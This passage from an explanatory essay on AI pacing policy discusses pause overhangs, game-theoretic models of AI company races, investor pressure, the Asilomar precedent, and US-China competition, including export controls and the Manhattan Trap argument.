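But the argument only works if the public's models are close to the best ones. In August and September 2026, OpenAI had stronger models internally than it had released to the public. Suppose a company uses each new model internally for six months before releasing it. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as Kinniment and colleagues estimate, the company's staff work with models that can handle tasks about three times as long as the public's models can. With the older doubling time of seven months, the tasks would be 1.8 times as long. The faster progress becomes, the less the public learns about current AI from a six-month-old model.

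If society prepares by living with each model, people also need time between releases. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, points out that gradual release gets much harder if people defending computer systems are still dealing with one powerful model when a freely downloadable equivalent comes out. Passing a law can already take longer than producing a new generation of models.

This is therefore a good argument against holding back a finished model while research continues at full speed. It doesn't count against training the next model later, and it supports a waiting period, since the public would then get each model before the next one is trained. People can also learn without a release. Other companies learned from the attack on Hugging Face because investigators published what had happened. Some models are too dangerous for people to learn about through general release.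 A company can give hospitals and software makers early access to a model that is good at hacking, so they can repair their systems first.

### Does progress jump when a pause ends?

Barnett objected to the 2023 letter, arguing that a pause would build up a hardware overhang. Suppose the computing power available to a developer doubles every six months. After a two-year ban on larger training runs, the developer could use 16 times as much compute as in its last run. Without the ban, it would have reached the same level in four steps, with a chance to study the models at each one.

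For this to happen, companies must keep making chips and better algorithms during the pause, and the pause must end suddenly. The jump must also be dangerous enough to outweigh the benefits of the extra time. A pause that also stopped the production of AI chips would build up a smaller overhang, though at a much higher economic cost. If regulators raised the limit on training runs in steps after the pause, developers couldn't use all the spare chips in one run.

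Political pressure may make it hard to end a pause gradually. The essay *We're not ready* warns that a pause could collapse because developers find methods the rules don't cover, or because the public decides that its supporters "cried wolf". Progress might then be much faster than if there had been no pause. Bostrom also worries that a pause might never end, and compares this to standing at the edge of cold water, always intending to swim but putting it off to another day.

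In March 2026 the policy writer Anton Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, argued that there is little overhang now. AI developers have tended to find new methods about as soon as there were enough chips to use them, so the supply of chips has limited the speed of progress. He thinks a pause would lose this advantage. A reply on LessWrong, *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, says the overhang hardly matters, because automating AI research would speed up progress far more than an overhang would.

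The two effects may add to each other, though. Davidson thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could hold back a runaway acceleration. Automated researchers with two years of unused chips wouldn't face that shortage at first. So the overhang could matter more once AI does most of the research, and ending a pause at that stage would take even more care.

Pacing avoids most of the overhang problem if capabilities keep rising in small steps, but some forms of pacing still build up an overhang. Lifland and colleagues, for example, propose capping capabilities research at 5% of a company's chips. If the cap ended all at once and a company went back to 50%, its capabilities research would have ten times as many chips. The cap would have to rise slowly to avoid this jump.

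Fast progress in the models themselves also creates gaps, which Thompson (2026) calls overhangs in *Frontier Overhangs*. He thinks that even if frontier companies are sincerely concerned about safety, pacing would also be strategically useful to them because it would give them time to reduce these gaps.

### Might AI development resume in a worse position?

Leicht makes a broader objection to a pause, addressed to people whose main concern is catastrophic risk. He argues that AI development is going better than anyone had a right to expect, and that a pause would give up these favourable conditions. Several private companies lead, so neither a government nor a monopolist controls the technology. The companies need enormous data centres, which regulators can find, and democracies control most of the supply chain. After a pause, other developers might start again elsewhere, perhaps with methods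 that need fewer chips and are easier to hide.

*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* answers that a pause is meant to gain time to improve the situation, not to gamble on new circumstances. Leicht conceded that this was fair and that he hadn't developed the point well. But he doubted that the investment behind today's AI industry would survive a pause. Companies would lose money and sell or repurpose chips. Everyone would still know that advanced AI was possible, and some would look for another way to build it.

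Leicht's argument is most convincing against a long halt that makes investors leave. He was responding to a bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez for a moratorium on building data centres, which might well drive investors away, but a three-month delay in one training run would not. Under pacing, companies would still train models and sell them to customers, so the industry would probably keep its present form. Leicht accepted this distinction in November. He still called a pause followed by a worse restart a "blunder", but thought pacing could give society and its defenders time to react.

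He also thinks that politicians will eventually try to slow AI down, even if no one has worked out a good way to do it. In that case, he expects them to shut down a lab or two or ban the deployment of new models. Companies that refuse every smaller delay could then face the kind of abrupt halt that Leicht warned about in March.

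## Why would a company that fears AGI still race to build it?

Several companies decide separately when to build AGI, and each has to guess what the others will do. In July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta warned that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* called this situation a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by racing no matter what the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced.

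Researchers at OpenAI had described the problem seven years earlier. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argued that competition could make AI companies spend less on safety than they would like. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) summarized the argument for the public. Drug companies also profit from getting to market early, but they don't generally compete by cutting safety. Askell and colleagues thought this was because regulators, courts and customers penalize them for unsafe products. These pressures are weaker for AI. Customers can't easily judge whether a model is safe, and a large enough disaster would cost more than any company could pay.

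### When caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early mathematical model of a race to AI. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of caution s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Caution slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which is safe with probability equal to that team's s and otherwise causes a disaster.

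How badly a team wants to win depends on its enmity, e, towards the other teams. A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team builds a safe AI. So a team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its caution by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is x × s × e/μ. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by x. This costs it x/n. Teams go on cutting until the gain no longer exceeds the cost, which happens when

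s = μ / (e × n)

or at full caution if the formula gives more than 1. Teams are less cautious when there are more of them and when they dislike each other more. They are more cautious when μ is large, because cutting corners seldom changes the winner if capabilities differ widely.

The table shows the results of their formulas when μ is 2, so the gap between two teams can be up to twice the speed a team gains by dropping all caution.

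| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader takes only as much caution as its lead allows. When teams consider a rival's win as bad as an AI disaster (an enmity of 1), a team with a lead of 0.3 builds an AI that is safe 30% of the time. In this example, two teams that don't know who is ahead both take full precautions.

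Adding teams can reduce the risk, however, if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team seldom beats many others. When capability matters little and enmity is low, it can also be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

The model assumes that being first is worth a lot, which isn't always true. Askell and colleagues pointed out that later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and that in many markets they do better than the leader. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) presents a newer model in which competition can make companies release AI too early, but can also make them wait to let a rival do the experimenting.

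### A game between two companies

Suppose two companies compete for a prize worth 10, and each would lose 20 in a disaster. If both go slowly, there is no disaster and each wins half the time, so each can expect 5. If one or both race, a disaster happens with probability d. When there is no disaster, a lone racer wins 80% of the time, and if both race, each wins half the time.

When d is 0.1, a company that races alone has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 5.2. The table gives one company's expected payoff in each case.

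| What the companies do | d = 0.1 | d = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both go slowly | 5 | 5 |
| It races, its rival goes slowly | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| It goes slowly, its rival races | −0.2 | −2.4 |
| Both race | 2.5 | 0 |

When the chance of disaster is 10%, each company does better by racing, whatever its rival does. So both race and get a payoff of 2.5 each, though they could have had 5 each if both had gone slowly. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust doesn't help, because a company that is certain its rival will go slowly still gains by racing.

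When the risk is 20%, a company that trusts its rival to go slowly prefers to go slowly too, because racing alone would give it a payoff of only 2.4. A company that expects its rival to race should still race. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt. The game takes this form once the risk rises above about 10.7%.

How much trust a company needs depends on the risk. At a 20% risk, going slowly is better if the company thinks there is at least a 48% chance that its rival will do the same. At a 12% risk, it has to be 88% sure. In an assurance game, inspections that make each company confident that the other is going slowly could be enough to keep both from racing. The prisoner's dilemma also requires a penalty for racing. At a 10% risk, a penalty of more than 0.2 makes going slowly the better reply to a slow rival, and one of more than 2.7 makes it better even against a rival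 that races.

Companies may also disagree about the risk. Suppose company A puts the chance of disaster at 5% and company B puts it at 20%. A expects 6.6 from racing alone and will race whatever B does. B knows this and races too, because it expects 0 from racing and −2.4 from holding back. B is already racing despite its fear of disaster, so persuading it that the danger is greater might not help. Someone has to persuade A that the danger is greater, or penalize A for racing.

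In the game, a second racer adds no danger. If B's racing instead raised the risk from 20% to more than about 30%, B would do better to go slowly even while A raced. A company that says it has no choice but to race is therefore assuming that its own racing adds little danger.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post, makes a similar argument with a game in which nobody gets anything unless someone builds superintelligence. An agreement not to build becomes an assurance game once the chance of disaster exceeds W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm of a disaster. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%, and the post lists Amodei and Musk among those who have put the risk at least that high. One reader objected that for someone who would otherwise grow old and die, winning might mean living almost forever. That would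 make W much larger and raise the threshold.

Askell and colleagues listed five conditions that make cooperation easier, each of which corresponds to part of the worked game. Companies cooperate more readily if they trust each other, gain a lot when everyone cooperates, and lose a lot when nobody does. It also helps if a company loses little by cooperating alone and gains little by cheating. The gain from cheating can matter as much as the risk. If a lone racer won 60% of the time instead of 80%, a company with a slow rival would do better to go slowly too at any risk above about 4%.

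### Races in which companies can respond

Real companies can change their speed over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that care only about profit and adjust their speed continuously while safety work advances at a steady rate. A disaster would end both companies' profits, and it can happen only when the more advanced of their AIs is ahead of safety work. If the risk is low, they always race. If it is moderate, they may either race or keep pace with safety work, depending on what each expects of the other. If it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and both can keep to the safe pace out of self-interest. Faster safety work also makes restraint easier.

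In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy makes restraint harder, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that it was safer for teams to know less about their rivals. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose their level of caution once, so knowing about their rivals only shows them how close the race is. Fudenberg and Koh let companies respond to what they learn, and a company that can hide its progress for longer gets further ahead before its rival notices. Their model is closer to AI in 2026, when companies release new systems every few months and often have better ones internally.

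Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, studied how companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety. With more companies in the race, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. When there are enough companies, they race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. In an article from the public policy school UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explained that a disaster would hit a company whether or not it raced, so it might as well try to win.

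The worked game has the same feature. At a 30% risk, two racing companies can expect −2.5 each, but a company that goes slowly while its rival races can expect −4.6. A chief executive can therefore sincerely believe that the race is a mistake, ask the government to restrain everyone, and still spend billions of dollars on racing. An insincere executive might do the same, and we can't use the model to distinguish between them.

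#### How much would one company's restraint achieve?

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors expect rivals to slow down if one company can convincingly commit to caution. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful. Gan's model also starts from the AI Futures Project's worked example, in which development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, but it has three competing companies instead of one. If the three companies moved at the pace that was best for them together, development would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%.

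Competition pushes the companies to this pace for two reasons. Each wants to reach AGI early to win customers from the others, and each counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. A racing company will delay another month only if that removes 33 times as much danger as would justify the delay under a common rule.

If only one company slows to the best common pace, its rivals reduce the share of computing power they use for capabilities research from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. A small step towards caution by one company can instead make its rivals speed up if the prize is small compared with what every surviving company keeps.

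Gan assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on capabilities research, then calculated how strong the competition for customers had to be to make them do so. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to cause today's pace, but it can't show that competition is the cause. The result also depends on how dangerous racing is. If full speed carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the ratio falls from 33 to about 7.

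#### Do people respond to the risk?

All these models assume that decision makers weigh the risk carefully, but people may not. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studied pairs of volunteers who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice paid more and moved them forward 1.5 steps instead of 1, but it increased their risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

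Volunteers were about as willing to choose unsafe development when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%. Their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The clearest pattern was that they chose unsafe development more often after their opponent had just done so. They also seemed to choose it more often when they were behind, though the statistical evidence for that was weaker. The researchers hadn't planned either analysis in advance.

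This fits the idea that expectations about rivals drive a race. It also suggests that convincing executives that the danger is greater might change their behaviour less than the worked game implies. But a setback in the experiment hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment didn't test how people respond to a disaster they would share with their rival. Volunteers playing for small sums may also think less about the risk than a company's board would.

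### "Better us than someone less careful"

AI companies justify their speed by saying that someone will build AGI anyway, and that it had better be them. They rarely say that they are trapped. A related argument is that efforts to slow AI down mostly hold back careful developers. Grace attributes a version to the blogger Scott Alexander, who worried that reckless companies would then build AGI first.

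Whether this is a good reason to join a race depends on how the other companies react. Suppose one company's AI would have a 20% chance of causing a disaster. A more careful company, whose AI would have a 10% chance, enters the race and is equally likely to win. The overall risk falls to 15%. But if the first company hurries because it now has a rival, and its own risk rises to 30%, the overall risk returns to 20% and the careful company's entry hasn't reduced it. Every company can also easily believe that it is the careful one.

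Anthropic has a more developed argument, which Amodei calls the "Race to the Top". The company aims to show that responsible practices are possible and to put pressure on other companies to adopt them. Amodei says this doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. Anthropic publishes safety methods that others can use, and its reputation attracts good researchers. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice.

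Amodei says this strategy works best for the leading company, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, and says the company has several times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. He still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because of authoritarian states.

Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic competes on both safety practices and model capabilities, and encourages other companies to do the same, so those that copy its practices also try to catch up with its models. He thinks even the best practices are badly inadequate, though the tradeoff might be worthwhile if they were good enough. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company in second place can lead by example. Recruits who want to fit in at Anthropic might also exaggerate how much a practice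 mattered to them.

The recruiting story is plausible, but it comes from the head of the company it flatters. It is also most convincing for practices that require little sacrifice, such as publishing a safety method. But a company that slows down may lose the lead that makes its example influential. In Gan's model, rivals only partly match a company's caution. Amodei seems to have drawn a similar conclusion, since he now asks for laws that would control everyone's pace.

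### Pressure from investors and customers

The prize of 10 in the worked game stands for something very large. Anthropic and OpenAI both filed to go public in June 2026, a week apart. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, calculated that Anthropic would need between $345 billion and $450 billion in revenue in 2030 to justify its valuation of $965 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's revenue in May was equivalent to $47 billion a year, so it would have to grow seven to ten times in about four years, or by roughly 65% to 75% every year. OpenAI's latest valuation was $852 billion. Investors who paid such prices are counting on growth, and a chief executive who announces a year's delay has to explain to them where that growth will come from.

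A slowdown would affect far more than the companies' own investors. Axios reported in July that about 40% of the US stock market depended on expectations about AI, and called building data centres and other AI infrastructure the most expensive bet of its kind in history. This gives politicians and pension funds a reason to dislike a slowdown too.

Spending commitments add indirectly to the pressure to race. A company that has promised to pay for chips and data centres must pay whether or not it trains a better model, so it has to find revenue. It can earn money by using the chips to serve customers with its existing models, so the commitments give it a reason to race only if customers will pay much less for an older model.

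Some evidence suggests that customers would leave a slower company. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise (2026)* cites figures showing that the share of large organizations using at least three families of models rose from 68% to 81% in about a year. JPMorgan built a portal for more than 200,000 employees so that it could switch between outside models. When a rival releases a better model, a customer like this can move more of its work to the rival without canceling a contract.

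Yet only 11% of teams changed provider in a year. Many customers also seem more worried about cost than capability. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that 40% of nearly 1,000 companies surveyed by Bain, a consulting firm, said AI had reduced their costs by less than 10%. Altman called corporate concern about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far". A company could respond with cheaper models or better support, neither of which requires getting closer to AGI.

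A leading company that delayed by a few months would probably lose some sales but survive. A delay of several years, while its rivals kept going, would be much more dangerous. Gan places the effect of a year between these, assuming that a company a year ahead of two equally matched rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level. Nobody has measured the real figure, which determines how much a company gains by racing alone.

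### Does there have to be a race?

Grace thinks people exaggerate the economic forces behind technology. Infections were killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year when Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Concerns about safety or ethics have slowed nuclear energy, genetically modified food and geoengineering. Countries have hardly pursued human cloning or the genetic modification of people, though doing so might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement against it.

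She also objects to treating all cooperation as a prisoner's dilemma. Almost nobody eats sand, even without a treaty against it, because people know it would be bad for them. If AI would probably destroy its makers along with everyone else, they have no more reason to build it than to eat sand. They might still build it by mistake or because they underestimated the risk. People also avoid some things because others would disapprove, and disapproval can change what researchers work on and what companies think they can get away with.

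The worked game partly supports this. If both companies believe the risk is high and expect each other to go slowly, neither has a reason to race. But a company that expects its rival to race may race too, even if it knows the danger. Eating sand is different because nobody benefits from eating it, even when other people do.

One of Grace's examples is closer to the situation of AI companies. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Some of them feared that an altered bacterium might spread cancer or resist antibiotics. In July 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists around the world to put off certain experiments. Scientists generally complied, although many were competing to make discoveries in the field. In February 1975, about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and agreed to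 replace the moratorium with safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments and still ruled out the most dangerous ones. The National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research in the United States, issued guidelines in 1976.

This shows that competing researchers can stop before anyone has been harmed, even without a law. It also shows how a halt can be temporary without collapsing. But the biologists had an easier task. They gave up only some kinds of experiment, for about seven months. A rival who ignored the moratorium might have won a scientific prize, but not a market worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The main American funder could also withhold grants to enforce the rules that followed.

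Secrecy was also less of a problem for the biologists' moratorium. A biologist who broke it could get credit for a discovery only by publishing, which would have revealed the breach. An AI company can use a new model for its own research for months without telling anyone, and keep the head start this gives it.

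## Does competition with China rule out slowing down?

A US law could hold every American company to the same pace, which would remove much of the pressure they put on each other. But it wouldn't bind companies in China. If American companies slowed down by more than their lead, Chinese developers could overtake them, and the Chinese government might end up with the most capable AI.

Donald Trump rejects a slowdown because of competition with China. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters in September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Pacing the Frontier*. Thiessen's Washington Post column *The AI danger that matters most?* (2026) presents a stronger version of the argument, from Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril. If the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in long-range missiles, the United States could have caught up by building them faster. But if AI builds better AI, the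 country in front may keep improving faster than its rival, and falling behind may be "never recoverable". On this view, recursive self-improvement increases the danger of being second as well as the danger of rushing.

Amodei wrote in September that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the world, but he thinks the United States can use part of its own lead for safety. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he imagined that with a two-year lead, the country might spend six months making sure its AI was safe. More recently he has said that the lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Spending the same share of that lead, a quarter, would leave six weeks to three months for safety.

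David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, has warned that slowing down gives rivals the advantage. Yet in September he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down and ask for nothing in return, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He opposed an approval regime and preferred product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm their products cause. These views are compatible if only one company slows down, because the others would keep the US ahead. But if all of them took his advice, China could catch up just as it could if a law slowed them down.

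### How far ahead is the United States?

Most estimates put the US lead over China at under a year. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published in November 2026, Dan Wang puts it at six to nine months. Brookings, a think tank, says the best Chinese models are behind by "several months or more". Gould and Bostock calculated a four-month delay for one of Amodei's waiting periods. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, that delay would use up roughly half to two thirds of the lead Wang describes.

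Release dates and benchmark scores are imperfect measures of the lead because they leave out models that companies haven't released. The same lead in months is also a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. At the recent growth rate of time horizons, a nine-month lead means American models can handle tasks nearly six times as long as Chinese models can, compared with 2.4 times at the older rate.

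The gap in computing power is much larger. Wang says the United States has about seven times as much as China, and another estimate is nine times. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains that Chinese models can still be competitive because China has enough chips for a few high-priority projects. The shortage mostly limits how many companies can work at the frontier, how many models they can train at once and how many customers they can serve.

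China competes best on price. Baker (2026) says in *The Silicon Valley-Chinese AI Football Game is Tied 28-28* that Chinese companies typically charge less than a fifth as much as American ones, and often less than a tenth, for models that are close to the best and in some areas better. Some Chinese models are also open-weight, so customers can download and run them on their own computers. A company that doesn't need the best model may choose one of these even if America has a large lead at the frontier. Racing to AGI does little to win such customers back. Pacing could help if companies used the freed chips to serve customers at lower prices.

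### Can more chips pay for a slowdown?

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organization Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the US advantage over China comes from its computing power, about nine times China's, rather than its research lead of a few months. On this view, American companies could do less capabilities research and still keep up.

The gap between individual companies is smaller. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart. Because extra chips bring diminishing returns, this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast if the two companies' models are equally good. That is close to the square root of 3.5, and Gan also uses a square-root relationship.

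We can use this to estimate how much the advantage allows the American company to slow down. Suppose both companies now use half their chips for capabilities research, and only the American company cuts its share.

| American company's share for capabilities research | Its research speed compared with the Chinese company's |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 times as fast |
| 29% | 1.4 times as fast |
| 14% | Equally fast |
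| 5% | 0.6 times as fast |

At 29%, one of Parrack's suggestions, the American company still does twice as much capabilities research as its Chinese rival. The 5% cap that Lifland and colleagues propose would make it slower than its rival, but if the American company started eight months ahead, the Chinese company would need about 20 months to catch up. If the required safety research doubled the effective share, catching up would take about four years. So the advantage in chips can offset a large cut in capabilities research, and a stricter cap would use up the lead only gradually.

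Parrack adds that pacing may not slow companies much overall, because accidents also cause delays. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. This is a good reason for care only if slower companies have fewer accidents. Pacing would also give companies time to protect their models from spies, who could otherwise steal them and erase the companies' lead overnight.

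Chips are also used to run AI that already exists. If China put half its computing power into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left for everything else as China. It could run several AI defenders for every Chinese attacker. This is reassuring if the two countries' models are about equally capable. Having more defenders would help less against an attacker that could find weaknesses the defenders couldn't understand.

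Parrack considers three objections: China might pool its chips while American companies can't, export controls might fail, and the United States might lose its lead by accident.

The possibility that China could pool its computing power in one project is a serious problem for the argument. If a leading Chinese company has less than about 29% of the country's computing power, a project that used all of the country's computing power would have more than any single American company. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China needs only enough chips in one place, not as many as the United States. It estimates that China could match training runs on about 100,000 chips and possibly keep pace up to 300,000–500,000. But it also projects that a frontier model will need millions of chips by 2030 if trends continue, which would make pooling much harder.

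The US could more easily reverse an accidental loss of its lead if American companies still had their chips. A company that raised the share of its chips used for capabilities research from 5% back to 50% could do that research about three times as fast, so the overhang would also be a useful reserve. But the government would have to notice that China was catching up, and Chinese companies can keep their best models internal too. If Brose is right about self-improving AI, the government might notice too late.

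### Are export controls enough to keep the lead?

Export controls make pacing easier because they slow China without speeding up American research. Amodei told ChinaTalk that the controls were probably the best way to create a margin for safety work. Testifying for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic has a commercial interest in restraining its Chinese competitors, though people with no such interest also think chips matter.

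Some AI chips have reached China despite the export controls. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) reports that smuggling has drawn widespread attention in Congress, and predicts that controls alone will largely fail to slow China. American Action Forum lists several bills on access to computing power. One of them, the Chip Security Act, would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorized places.

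Legal chip sales to China may matter as much as smuggling. The Trump administration was reportedly planning to sell China chips about 18 months behind the best, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*. Nvidia's H200, an older American chip, has about 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than Huawei's 910C, then China's best. If such sales reduced an American company's advantage in computing power over a Chinese rival from 3.5 times to twice, the American company would need 25% of its chips, instead of 14%, to match the rival's research. By selling these chips, the administration would make a slowdown riskier while citing China as the reason not to slow down.

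Some critics think export controls on chips backfire by pushing China to develop its own. According to a rebuttal published by Asia Society, these critics overstate how quickly and how well China is replacing American chips. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* objects more broadly to treating AI as a contest with one winner. There is a tension between denying China chips and asking for its cooperation, but controls can give China a reason to negotiate, since it has more to gain from a joint slowdown if it expects to lose a race.

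### Would China slow down too?

Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing AI development in the US would also slow China. Chinese companies can train their models on the outputs of American ones, a method called distillation, and could steal model weights or research methods. If American models were less capable, Chinese companies would have less to copy. Anthropic also says Chinese companies have stayed close to American ones partly by exploiting gaps in export controls, though it credits them with world-class talent.

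Suppose American developers are eight months ahead and work at half speed for a year, making six months' worth of progress. If Chinese developers keep going at full speed, the lead shrinks to two months. If half of China's progress depends on American progress and slows down with it, China makes nine months' worth of progress and the lead shrinks only to five months. No one knows the real proportion, and the slowdown in China would take time to appear, because Chinese developers could keep learning from models that already exist.

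Catching up is also easier than overtaking. A developer that is behind can copy methods that work, but once it draws level it has to find the next ones itself. China's record of following closely is therefore weaker evidence that it would pull ahead if American companies slowed down. Theft also weakens the case for racing. If Chinese spies can steal a new model soon after an American company trains it, racing gives the company little lasting advantage and gives China a better model.

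### Is the race worth winning?

Most of these replies assume that the United States should stay ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing isn't in a country's interest even if it wins. They identify four assumptions behind the case for racing:

- AGI is feasible soon.
- It would let whoever controls it dominate everyone else.
- A country's security depends on who gains that power.
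- Another country is racing or likely to race.

They first grant all four and argue that supporters of racing underestimate the risks. AI could take over, or a small group could use obedient AI to seize power. A rival could start a war to stop a country from getting AGI. A series of disruptions could make society collapse, or people could gradually hand so much power to AI that they couldn't get it back. Technical work on alignment addresses only the risk of AI taking over. Racing also makes safety tests less useful, because a country gains little from learning that its next model is dangerous if it feels unable to stop.

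They then question what a country would gain by racing. To dominate its rivals, it might need to be far ahead, not just first, and a large lead is hard to keep when rivals can steal models or sabotage data centres. They put AI companies at around level two or three on a five-level security scale, where the highest level can withstand the most determined attacks by powerful states.

They illustrate the argument with payoffs for one country, which they change as they go.

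| | Case for racing | With higher risks | With smaller gains too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only this country races | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Only the ranking of the numbers matters. In the first two columns, racing is better whatever the rival does. In the last column, a country gains nothing by racing alone, but it does better to race if its rival races. A country with any doubt about its rival would therefore still race.

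The conclusion therefore depends on their third argument, that there are better alternatives. Countries can influence whether their rivals race, and cooperation on safety has benefits of its own. A threat to sabotage any project that went too far might also deter racing, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that it could escalate to nuclear war. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race.

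#### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that racing to build superintelligence is self-defeating. Supporters of a race assume that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want to survive. If these assumptions are right, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the project was finished.

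The United States could avoid this danger if China didn't understand what superintelligence could do, but then China wouldn't be racing. The United States could also try to hide its project, but the project would probably be too large. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would have to be close, which would leave little time for safety.

A successful project would bring other dangers. For the project to gain a decisive advantage, its AI would probably have to improve very quickly, which would make it harder to control. If people did control it, the few in charge could use it against their own country's democracy.

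Katzke and Futerman describe the choice as a trust dilemma, the same kind of game as the assurance game between two companies. In their example, each country gets 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will too. If a lone racer got 9 instead of 2, that chance would have to be more than 50%. The numbers are illustrative, but they show how much the required trust depends on the payoff from racing alone.

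In another of their examples, the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't, it sees a 20% chance that China will, which it considers as bad as losing control itself. A government that cares mainly about national survival would build it. The example therefore supports seeking an agreement that China can be trusted to keep more than it supports stopping alone.

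The trap applies most clearly to people who, like Brose, think a lost lead could never be recovered. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities the lead is supposed to be in, how large it has to be and how it would turn into military power. If AI gives only an ordinary economic or military advantage, China has less reason to start a war over it, but the United States also has less reason to race, because coming second would be less harmful.

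The danger of war is hard to judge. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubted that the United States or China would go to war with a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless research, but thought this might change if the rival's AI was clearly improving itself very fast. A race could also make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

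### What China has said and done

Rendall and colleagues write that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". According to Brookings, its national programmes emphasize using AI in manufacturing, health care and government services, though its military and security agencies also want better AI. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years. China may lack the chips for a faster effort, and outsiders might not see a secret project. But the public evidence doesn't justify treating an all-out Chinese race as certain.

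The Chinese government condemned the September calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar's *Pacing the Frontier*. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that confrontation and "malicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI. We can't infer from this whether China would accept a joint slowdown, because Amodei's plan aims to preserve the American lead, and China would have reason to object to that even if it shared his fears about safety.

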